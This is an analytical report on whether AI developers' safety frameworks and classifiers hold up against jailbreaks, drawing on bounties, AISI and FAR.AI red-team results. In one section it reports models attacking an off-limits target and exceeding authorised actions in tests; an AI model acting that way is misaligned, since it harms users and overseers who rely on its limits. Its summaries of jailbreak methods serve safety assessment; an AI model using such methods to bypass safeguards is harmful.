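On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In the same post, it said a new wave of red-teaming was under way. OpenAI might have changed its mind if the testers had found something serious, but that would have been easier if it had waited for their results before announcing its view. Two days later, the system card confirmed that OpenAI's leaders, informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, had found the safeguards sufficient for a public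 launch.

Critics can object that OpenAI never said how much risk it was accepting, so no later evidence could show that it had accepted too much. The example safety case shows how hard it would be to defend any particular number. But even without estimating a probability, OpenAI could have said in advance what finding would stop the launch. It could have promised, for instance, not to release Astra if a tester with an ordinary account got it to complete an attack like the one on the browser.

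### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The four premises cover only people who misuse a model. OpenAI also has to show that a Critical model won't cause severe harm through actions nobody authorised. To test this for Astra, OpenAI set difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

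The next version appears to have done worse on this kind of question. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

A better jailbreak score would not have solved this problem, because jailbreak safeguards protect other people from a malicious user, and a model that exceeds its instructions can harm an honest user. Vetting users doesn't help much either, since the harm may occur at a trustworthy company that has given the model access to its systems.

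### When a rival's model changes the decision

Google and OpenAI can both consider competitors' models when they judge residual risk. Google DeepMind may also use less security than recommended for its model weights if comparable public models have weaker security.

If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model inconveniences legitimate users without preventing the attack. Google also says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

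The problem with this argument is that every developer can make it. Suppose two companies offer models that are equally useful to attackers, and either model is enough for an attack. Withdrawing only one would prevent no attacks, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk. But the companies are together responsible for all of the harm, because withdrawing both models would prevent it.

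The rules limit how far this can go. Google's example involves a competitor with weaker safeguards than its own, and OpenAI must share information to show it is still more protective than the competitor. Neither company could use these arguments to become the least careful developer, but both could come close to that developer's level and follow if it dropped further.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to announce when it has lowered its requirements, but it doesn't require an announcement for ordinary reviews, in which the Safety Advisory Group always considers the risk from competitors' models. The group could therefore accept a somewhat higher risk because of a competitor without formally changing any requirement, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce it.

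### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause development and release if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

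Version 3.0 removed the implied pledge. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that its ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the protections in its old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve.

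Before the change, Anthropic began with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if competitors did less. It now begins with more modest requirements and will adopt stricter protections if others do so or if it has a clear lead. The difference would matter most when nobody is sure what competitors are doing, because the starting requirements are then more likely to stay in place, and they are now looser.

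Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. Keeping the pledge and relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints, though they accept that dropping the pledge makes it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

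Anthropic attached two conditions that limit the harm. If it goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the Risk Report. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

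Williams and Freund worry that other developers will cite Anthropic's decision as a reason to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. To avoid this, a developer could publish the comparison whenever a competitor's model affected its decision, naming the model and explaining why its safeguards were weaker. Outsiders could then at least check whether the same help was available elsewhere.

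## How well tested safeguards have held against jailbreaks

A developer that releases a dangerous model because its safeguards are good is making a claim about jailbreaks. People often merge three such claims: that jailbreaks have become impossible, harder to find, or less useful to an attacker. A single success by a red team disproves the first claim. Testers can support the second by recording how long they worked. Testing the third requires comparing the jailbroken model's answers with those of the same model without safeguards, which few tests do.

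### Anthropic's bug bounty

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results of attacks on its own safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version of the classifiers that the company's policy now treats as a minimum standard. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output and can cut it off partway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. About 183 took an active part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. A program compared each answer with what the model would have said without safeguards. An answer with at least half as much detail counted as a success.

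The testers worked for an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, counting only answers as detailed as those the model would give without safeguards. By that standard, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful tester got answers to six across all their reports.

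The testers had some advantages over a real attacker. Anthropic told them how the safeguards worked and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed, and let them try again. But the test was also too easy on the safeguards in one way, because testers got paid once an answer reached half the full detail and had little reason to look for a better one. If no tester found a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the 3/*N* rule implies that similar testers would find fewer than one per 1,000 hours.

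The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it commercially unviable. This is the main weakness of the result, because it is much easier to stop attackers if a system can also refuse that many ordinary requests.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. The company reasonably decided that the classifier had not failed. An attacker could still exploit such an error, though, and a safeguard test that covers only the classifier would miss it.

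### The same model with and without classifiers

Anthropic then built a more practical version of its classifiers, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with programs instead of people. The test included 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds that the company had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The classifiers reduced the share of these attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

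The classifiers increased refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7 per cent more computation to run. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for people who asked about chemistry.

The two experiments tested different systems, so their best results can't be combined. The strict prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by people. The practical version, which refuses hardly any extra requests, went through an automated test that used a list of attacks prepared in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which adaptive attackers broke 12 published defences, is a good reason not to treat success against such a list as success against people.

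A smaller experiment compared the layers of the defence. Anthropic took a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty and ran them against several versions of the system:

- With no safety training, the model gave harmful help on about 16 per cent of the prompts.
- With refusal training alone, the figure was about 14 per cent.
- With a classifier on the input as well, it was 2 per cent.
- With classifiers on both input and output, it was 0.5 per cent.

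The figures start low because testers had often reworded the questions so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer. The comparison still suggests that the classifiers provided nearly all the protection and refusal training very little. The model dates from 2024, however, and refusal training may contribute more now. OpenAI measured a much higher refusal rate on jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra without classifiers, which suggests that refusal training has improved.

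### The public challenge and the later versions

Anthropic also opened a challenge to the public, and some participants succeeded, but universal jailbreaks were still rare. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a post from February 2026, reports one fully successful human attack on the classifiers in over 3,700 hours of red teaming. That result is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about one success per 780 hours.

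Jailbreaks were less rare in a version that refused fewer requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, report further bounties on four designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the normal detail. The table counts it as universal if it got answers to all eight.

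| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (original = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
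| Production version: a probe of the model's internal signals, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the original design. The prototype held up much better, although its design was broadly the same. The prototype's strict refusals probably explain part of the difference, but the testers may also have become more skilled.

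The production version, which Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack with one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they evaluated. The numbers are too small to establish that. If the production version were only as good as the two-stage design above it in the table, testers would still have found no more than one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time. If it were only as good as the original, they would have done so about 12 per cent of the time. (Both calculations assume independent attempts.)

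The saving in computation is much better established, with the production version using about a thirtieth as much as the original design. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent, but the original design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent when they rebuilt it, so most of the improvement came before the new designs. Overall, the experiments show fairly clearly that Anthropic reduced the computation its safeguards need without noticeably weakening them.

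According to a footnote about the two-stage design, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that had relied on the bounty alone would not have learned that experts could break the system.

### An automated attack on two companies' classifiers

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks for biological questions against Anthropic's classifiers and the classifier that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier successful attack of this kind. The attack cost about $330 to run against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's.

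Those prices make the safeguards look much weaker than they were. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Each run also took more than 600,000 requests. AISI tested OpenAI's system with accounts that the company had exempted from bans, and OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account that set off so many alarms. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop people with less skill and fewer resources than AISI.

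However, most of the cost was in developing the attack, and an attacker who obtained a working copy would not have to pay it again, so AISI withheld its code and some details. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added countermeasures, but AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. The attack supports OpenAI's practice of assessing monitoring separately from robustness, because it got past the classifiers but would have been conspicuous to anyone counting how many requests they flagged.

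The attack also shows how little thousands of hours of testing by people say about how a well-designed program would do.

### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI has tested safeguards for longer than most outside bodies, and its results are the best evidence of a trend. In May 2024, it found that every model it tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks and that some gave harmful answers without one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, stated that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it examined.

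The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

The fortyfold increase comes from only two systems, which AISI doesn't name. If they belong to different companies, the increase may reflect how careful each developer was instead of progress over time. AISI says that progress can seem rapid or very muted depending on which systems and subjects one compares. In its latest tests, basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. However, AISI's red team had presumably become more skilled in the six months between the two tests, so the increase in hours may understate how much the later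 system had improved.

The 2026 results mostly concern cyber attacks. AISI's red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The chatbot was probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

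For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and called its testing more intensive than for any earlier release. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, adds that these jailbreaks enabled the model to develop exploits by itself. The title overstates the danger, because AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning its testers knew more about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, and OpenAI says it reproduces, patches and retests reported jailbreaks.

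Claude Fable 5 may be the one exception to AISI's record of success. In June 2026, Anthropic said that AISI, the US government, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the model's cyber safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. If AISI's part of the work was comparable to its earlier tests, the result would be a considerable achievement. But the claim comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which the company wrote while trying to get its product back on the market. The statement doesn't break down the hours by tester, and Anthropic itself thought that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

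AISI doesn't sell models, although red teams gain some prestige from breaking safeguards. Its results are strong evidence that jailbreaks are still possible, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do, because AISI's testers are experts and often have better access.

### Public competitions and more capable models

AISI tested whether safeguards improve by themselves as models become more intelligent, which might happen because a more capable model should be better at recognising a trick. It ran a selection of attacks from a public competition, the Agent Security Challenge, on a range of models and compared the success rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The competition is the subject of a joint paper by AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI.

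Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitors don't improve too, for example because the model can process a language that the monitors can't.

A competition is a good source of new attacks because it attracts many more kinds of attacker than a company could hire. But the attacks AISI selected were a fixed set, so the exact correlation shouldn't be given much weight. OpenAI's own results still support the same conclusion. Without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5, despite being more capable, and resistance fell in GPT-6.2.

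### Four models under the same attacks

Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which doesn't show how it compares with competitors' models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried to correct this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It split known jailbreaks into components, built a program that recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

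| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber attack alone |

FAR.AI's tests of four models are the clearest evidence that jailbreaking has become harder for some models and not for others. All four models faced the same attacks, so differences in the red teams' skill can't explain the results. Some successful jailbreaks used material that a person could find with about fifteen minutes of searching. FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found and that other developers use them.

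The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much safeguard tests depend on the attacker. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, while AISI reportedly found one in every round of testing. They can both be right, because FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, while AISI used experts who could study the system and adapt. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

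The dollar figures are therefore useful for ranking models but poor estimates of what an attacker would pay. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's program, which makes them too low for most people, and who doesn't learn from his failures, which makes them too high for an expert. FAR.AI has some interest in the outcome, since it promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards and has tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. But OpenAI's model did as well as Anthropic's, so the results show no obvious favouritism.

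FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak is also less strict than Anthropic's. An attack that answered seven of Anthropic's eight questions would count as universal under FAR.AI's definition, but Anthropic would record it only as a high-risk jailbreak.

### Biology, cyber attack and ordinary harmful content

Most of the progress in safeguards has been against biological misuse. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI's red team, which he leads, needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI's report confirms that such gaps occur within a single model.

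Companies deliberately prioritized safeguards against weapons misuse. Anthropic, for example, trained its classifiers on weapons and left most other subjects to the model's own refusals. Blocking detailed questions about dangerous pathogens also inconveniences few people, because few have a harmless reason to ask them. AISI found that even in well-defended subjects, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

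Requests for help with cyber attacks are harder to block because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing, and the evidence of progress is mixed. AISI took six hours to jailbreak OpenAI's newest chatbot in this domain, which is close to its figures for biology and suggests that at least one developer has extended serious protection to cyber attack. But AISI succeeded in every round on GPT-5.6, so experts could still get through. For Grok 4.5, cyber attack was the domain that took the least effort to jailbreak.

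Developers rely mainly on refusal training for ordinary harmful content, such as harassment or sexual material, and they usually measure how often such content appears in everyday use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past conversations using the new model and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of its replies would break the company's harassment policy. It predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05 per cent of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07 per cent. These low rates mostly reflect use by people who aren't trying to bypass the safeguards, so an expert could still need only 10 minutes to do so.

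This unevenness is partly reasonable for a safety framework, because one offensive answer does limited damage. It becomes a problem if a company presents a result for biology as though it described the whole model.

Models with published weights are an exception in every subject. According to Davies's talk, they are about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. Users can remove the safeguards from their own copies, which the developer can't patch.

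### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market

In June 2026, a jailbreak that Anthropic describes as minor led to the withdrawal of a major commercial model. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

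Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models for narrow jailbreaks, no developer could release anything.

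Anthropic argues that the jailbreak, however easily the researchers found it, gave attackers no help they couldn't get elsewhere. The argument is good if the facts are right, but they come from the company that was losing customers. Outsiders had little to check the claim against, because the directive gave no details of the concern and, according to Anthropic, the government provided only verbal evidence.

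Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only that technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, reviewed the safeguards, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

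### Whether a jailbroken model is less useful

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it gets only some of the answers or makes the answers worse. In Anthropic's bounty, even the most successful tester got full answers to only six of ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used this result to assume that an attacker would have a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. An attacker who needed ten detailed answers would then have a 0.6 per cent chance of getting them all (0.6¹⁰).

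The researchers present their model as an illustration, and it probably overstates how well the safeguards work. It treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. A real attacker who failed on one question could try a different jailbreak the next day or look up the answer in a library.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. They gave Claude Opus 4 the science questions from GPQA, first normally and then in the form that two jailbreaks would require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent with the other. The lower score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

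This loss of accuracy can matter a good deal in a long project. If an attacker needed ten correct answers in a row and the model were as accurate as on the test, the milder of the two jailbreaks would reduce the chance of getting all ten from about 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. A novice would also find it hard to tell which answers were wrong.

AISI's results are less encouraging, because its universal jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Both findings can be true because some jailbreaks reduce a model's performance much more than others. Attackers will prefer the ones that reduce it least, and Cunningham and colleagues expect them to find better ones. Models are also improving, so a jailbreak that makes a new model perform only as well as last year's model did without safeguards still leaves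 the attacker with a capable assistant.

The claim that jailbreaks have become less useful has the weakest support of the three still made after a test goes well. Most testers record whether the model complied, and AISI warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. None of these experiments gave novices a jailbroken model and measured their progress. AISI has run a similar trial with ordinary access to models, in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. If AISI repeated the trial with a jailbroken model and an unprotected one, it could measure how much of that help the jailbroken model still gives.

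## Whether the frameworks themselves reduce the risk

Some developers have made their models much harder to jailbreak, but they might have done so without a framework. A company whose chatbot helps somebody build a weapon can expect lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and any of these is a reason to invest in safeguards. A framework has reduced the risk only if the company did something because of it and fewer attackers got dangerous help as a result.

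### The five premises

The usual argument for frameworks needs five premises:

1. Developers notice in time that a model has reached a threshold.
2. Reaching the threshold brings stronger safeguards than the model would otherwise have had.
3. Testing finds the serious failures in those safeguards.
4. The developer fixes the failures or holds back the release.
5. Attackers can't get equally good help somewhere else.

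A framework prevents misuse by this route only if all five conditions hold for the same model. If each held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nobody knows the real percentages, but a company could do fairly well on each condition and still prevent much less misuse than its framework suggests.

### Noticing a threshold in time

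The largest developers now add safeguards when they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, so an ambiguous test result does less damage than it once would have. Other developers' frameworks are weaker on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Seven of the twelve said little or nothing about how often the company would evaluate its models. Naver's framework was one of the clearest, with tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. None of the twelve companies had committed to a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list.

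A company can also remove a threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, from August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attack.

Even a careful test can come too late if employees are already using the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside tests relate to internal use. OpenAI said outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". Late testing matters more for the kind of accident that led to the Hugging Face break-in than for misuse by the public.

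### Whether crossing a threshold brings stronger safeguards

The cleanest test would be to take two copies of one model, apply the framework to only one, and have the same people attack both. No developer appears to have published such an experiment. Anthropic came close to creating the conditions for one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard and, on the same day, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the previous standard. Running the same red-team exercise on both would have been informative, but no such exercise seems to be public.

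The next best evidence comes from comparing two models from the same company, one above a risk threshold and one below it. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk, but had rated an earlier model, o3, below that level. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and found GPT-5's safeguards against CBRN misuse stronger than o3's, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. This is what we would expect if crossing a threshold leads a company to strengthen its safeguards, but OpenAI also had several more months to improve its methods.

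GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cyber attack, refused more of the cyber jailbreak prompts than GPT-6 Sol, which it rated High. The two models came out within three weeks of each other, so time is a weaker explanation for the difference. But Sol is also the cheaper model, and OpenAI may have spent less on it. The later drop in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2, which is also rated Critical, suggests a Critical rating doesn't reliably keep refusals strong.

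Comparing the subjects a framework covers with those it leaves out gives mixed evidence on whether its thresholds matter. Anthropic's framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and the company built its first classifiers for those subjects, as one would expect if the thresholds mattered. But Claude Fable 5 also has strong cyber safeguards, even though Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attack, so a company evidently doesn't need a threshold to take a danger seriously.

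Of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Google has a threshold for manipulation, yet its model did worst in a test of harmful persuasion. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused to try to persuade people of harmful things, including the abuse of a child. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10 per cent of the time.

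Google could fairly reply that its threshold concerns how far a model can change people's beliefs, while FAR.AI measured whether the model was willing to try. A willing but unpersuasive model could be below the threshold and need no extra safeguards under the framework. But this means that knowing the framework covers a subject is little help in predicting how the model will respond to a harmful request.

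Disclosing test results may also lead companies to improve their safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on this test by August 2025, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* attributes fixes at Google and OpenAI partly to FAR.AI's disclosure of its results. FAR.AI has an interest in claiming credit, but the explanation is plausible, because an embarrassing result gives a company a reason to act whether or not its framework covers the subject. The improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro.

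The same unevenness appears at xAI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5, in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of four models. With expert-designed attacks, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. The number for each other subject stayed about the same or rose. xAI's limit on answering restricted queries covers both chemical and biological weapons, so the limit alone can't explain why only biology improved.

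### Finding failures and acting on them

Outsiders have found many of the serious failures. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four models. They found 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro that were universal in at least one subject. Of 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

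Most of the techniques came from public sources. Either xAI and Google had not found these failures in their own tests, or they found them and released the models anyway. Outsiders can't tell which, but it matters for the argument because the third premise fails in one case and the fourth in the other. A more innocent explanation is that a company may have judged its model to be below every threshold, in which case its framework might not have required stronger safeguards.

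Developers promise little that would make such failures easier to find. Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and G42 described any process for outsiders to verify safeguards against misuse, and both made it optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company had run a trial with human participants to measure the uplift from the flagship model it assessed.

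People also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5 came out, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots and claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic denied that the post demonstrated a jailbreak. Screenshots alone can't settle the disagreement, because somebody has to check whether the text in them includes anything the safeguards should have blocked.

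As for holding back a release, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions a leading developer, which it doesn't name, that recently delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. This is the behaviour a framework should produce. But the public record seems to contain no case in which a developer said it had cancelled a release because its safeguards failed a red-team test against jailbreaks. (OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour.)

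According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause when a model approaches a danger threshold. One of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, so its tone is unsurprising, but anyone can check the changes to the pledges in the companies' documents.

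### Strict frameworks and loose ones

If frameworks work, developers with better ones should have safeguards that are harder to break. Two organisations have scored the frameworks, which makes a rough comparison possible.

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave "may" a lower score than "will". The median score was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best provisions from each would have scored 51 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already written down.

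The Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts the evidence it had collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which was the safety framework. Four of the companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had not published a framework.

The table lists these scores beside two measures of safeguards: the number of universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found in its 1,000 random attempts, and each company's score on HarmBench, a fixed set of harmful requests. The HarmBench scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). A HarmBench score of 1 is the safest possible.

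| Developer | SaferAI's score for the framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade for the framework, 2026 | HarmBench, late 2025 | Universal jailbreaks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 0.92 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 0.98 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 0.66 | Not tested |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 0.65 | 18 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.40 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | 0.47 | Not tested |

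The two companies with the best frameworks also have the strongest safeguards, but there are good reasons to doubt that the frameworks are the cause. FAR.AI tested only four developers, and the results would match the order of the SaferAI scores by chance about one time in twelve. A company that worries about misuse will tend to write a better framework and build better safeguards, so the two would go together even if nobody consulted the framework.

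The wording of the frameworks explains the results badly. On the SaferAI criterion for safeguards against misuse, Google scored 40 per cent, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was far easier to jailbreak than their models. xAI has the only numerical limit on how often a model may answer restricted queries, and its model did worst. (Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit.)

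DeepSeek, which has no framework, did slightly better on HarmBench than xAI. This is weaker evidence against frameworks than it seems, because xAI released the tested model, Grok 4, a month before it finished its framework. HarmBench also has the usual weaknesses of a fixed test.

Law explains the differences between companies poorly, since the EU's duties apply to every developer that sells frontier models there, but it could explain some of the improvement over time. Reputation and customers may explain more of the differences, because a company that markets itself as careful has more to lose from a bad result. No published study separates these causes.

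The scores have limits too. SaferAI assessed only the text of the frameworks, so a company with careful staff but a framework that lacked detail would score badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent. It assessed Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite. Another project, AI Lab Watch, considers a wider range of evidence and gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, although SaferAI had put Meta slightly ahead of Google.

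The Future of Life Institute's overall grades cover much more than frameworks, including whistleblowing, privacy and military work. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is as much a political position as a safety practice. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta's grade has risen, and OpenAI's and xAI's have fallen.

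### Disputes over whether companies kept their word

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card by 9 April. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a model card later in April.

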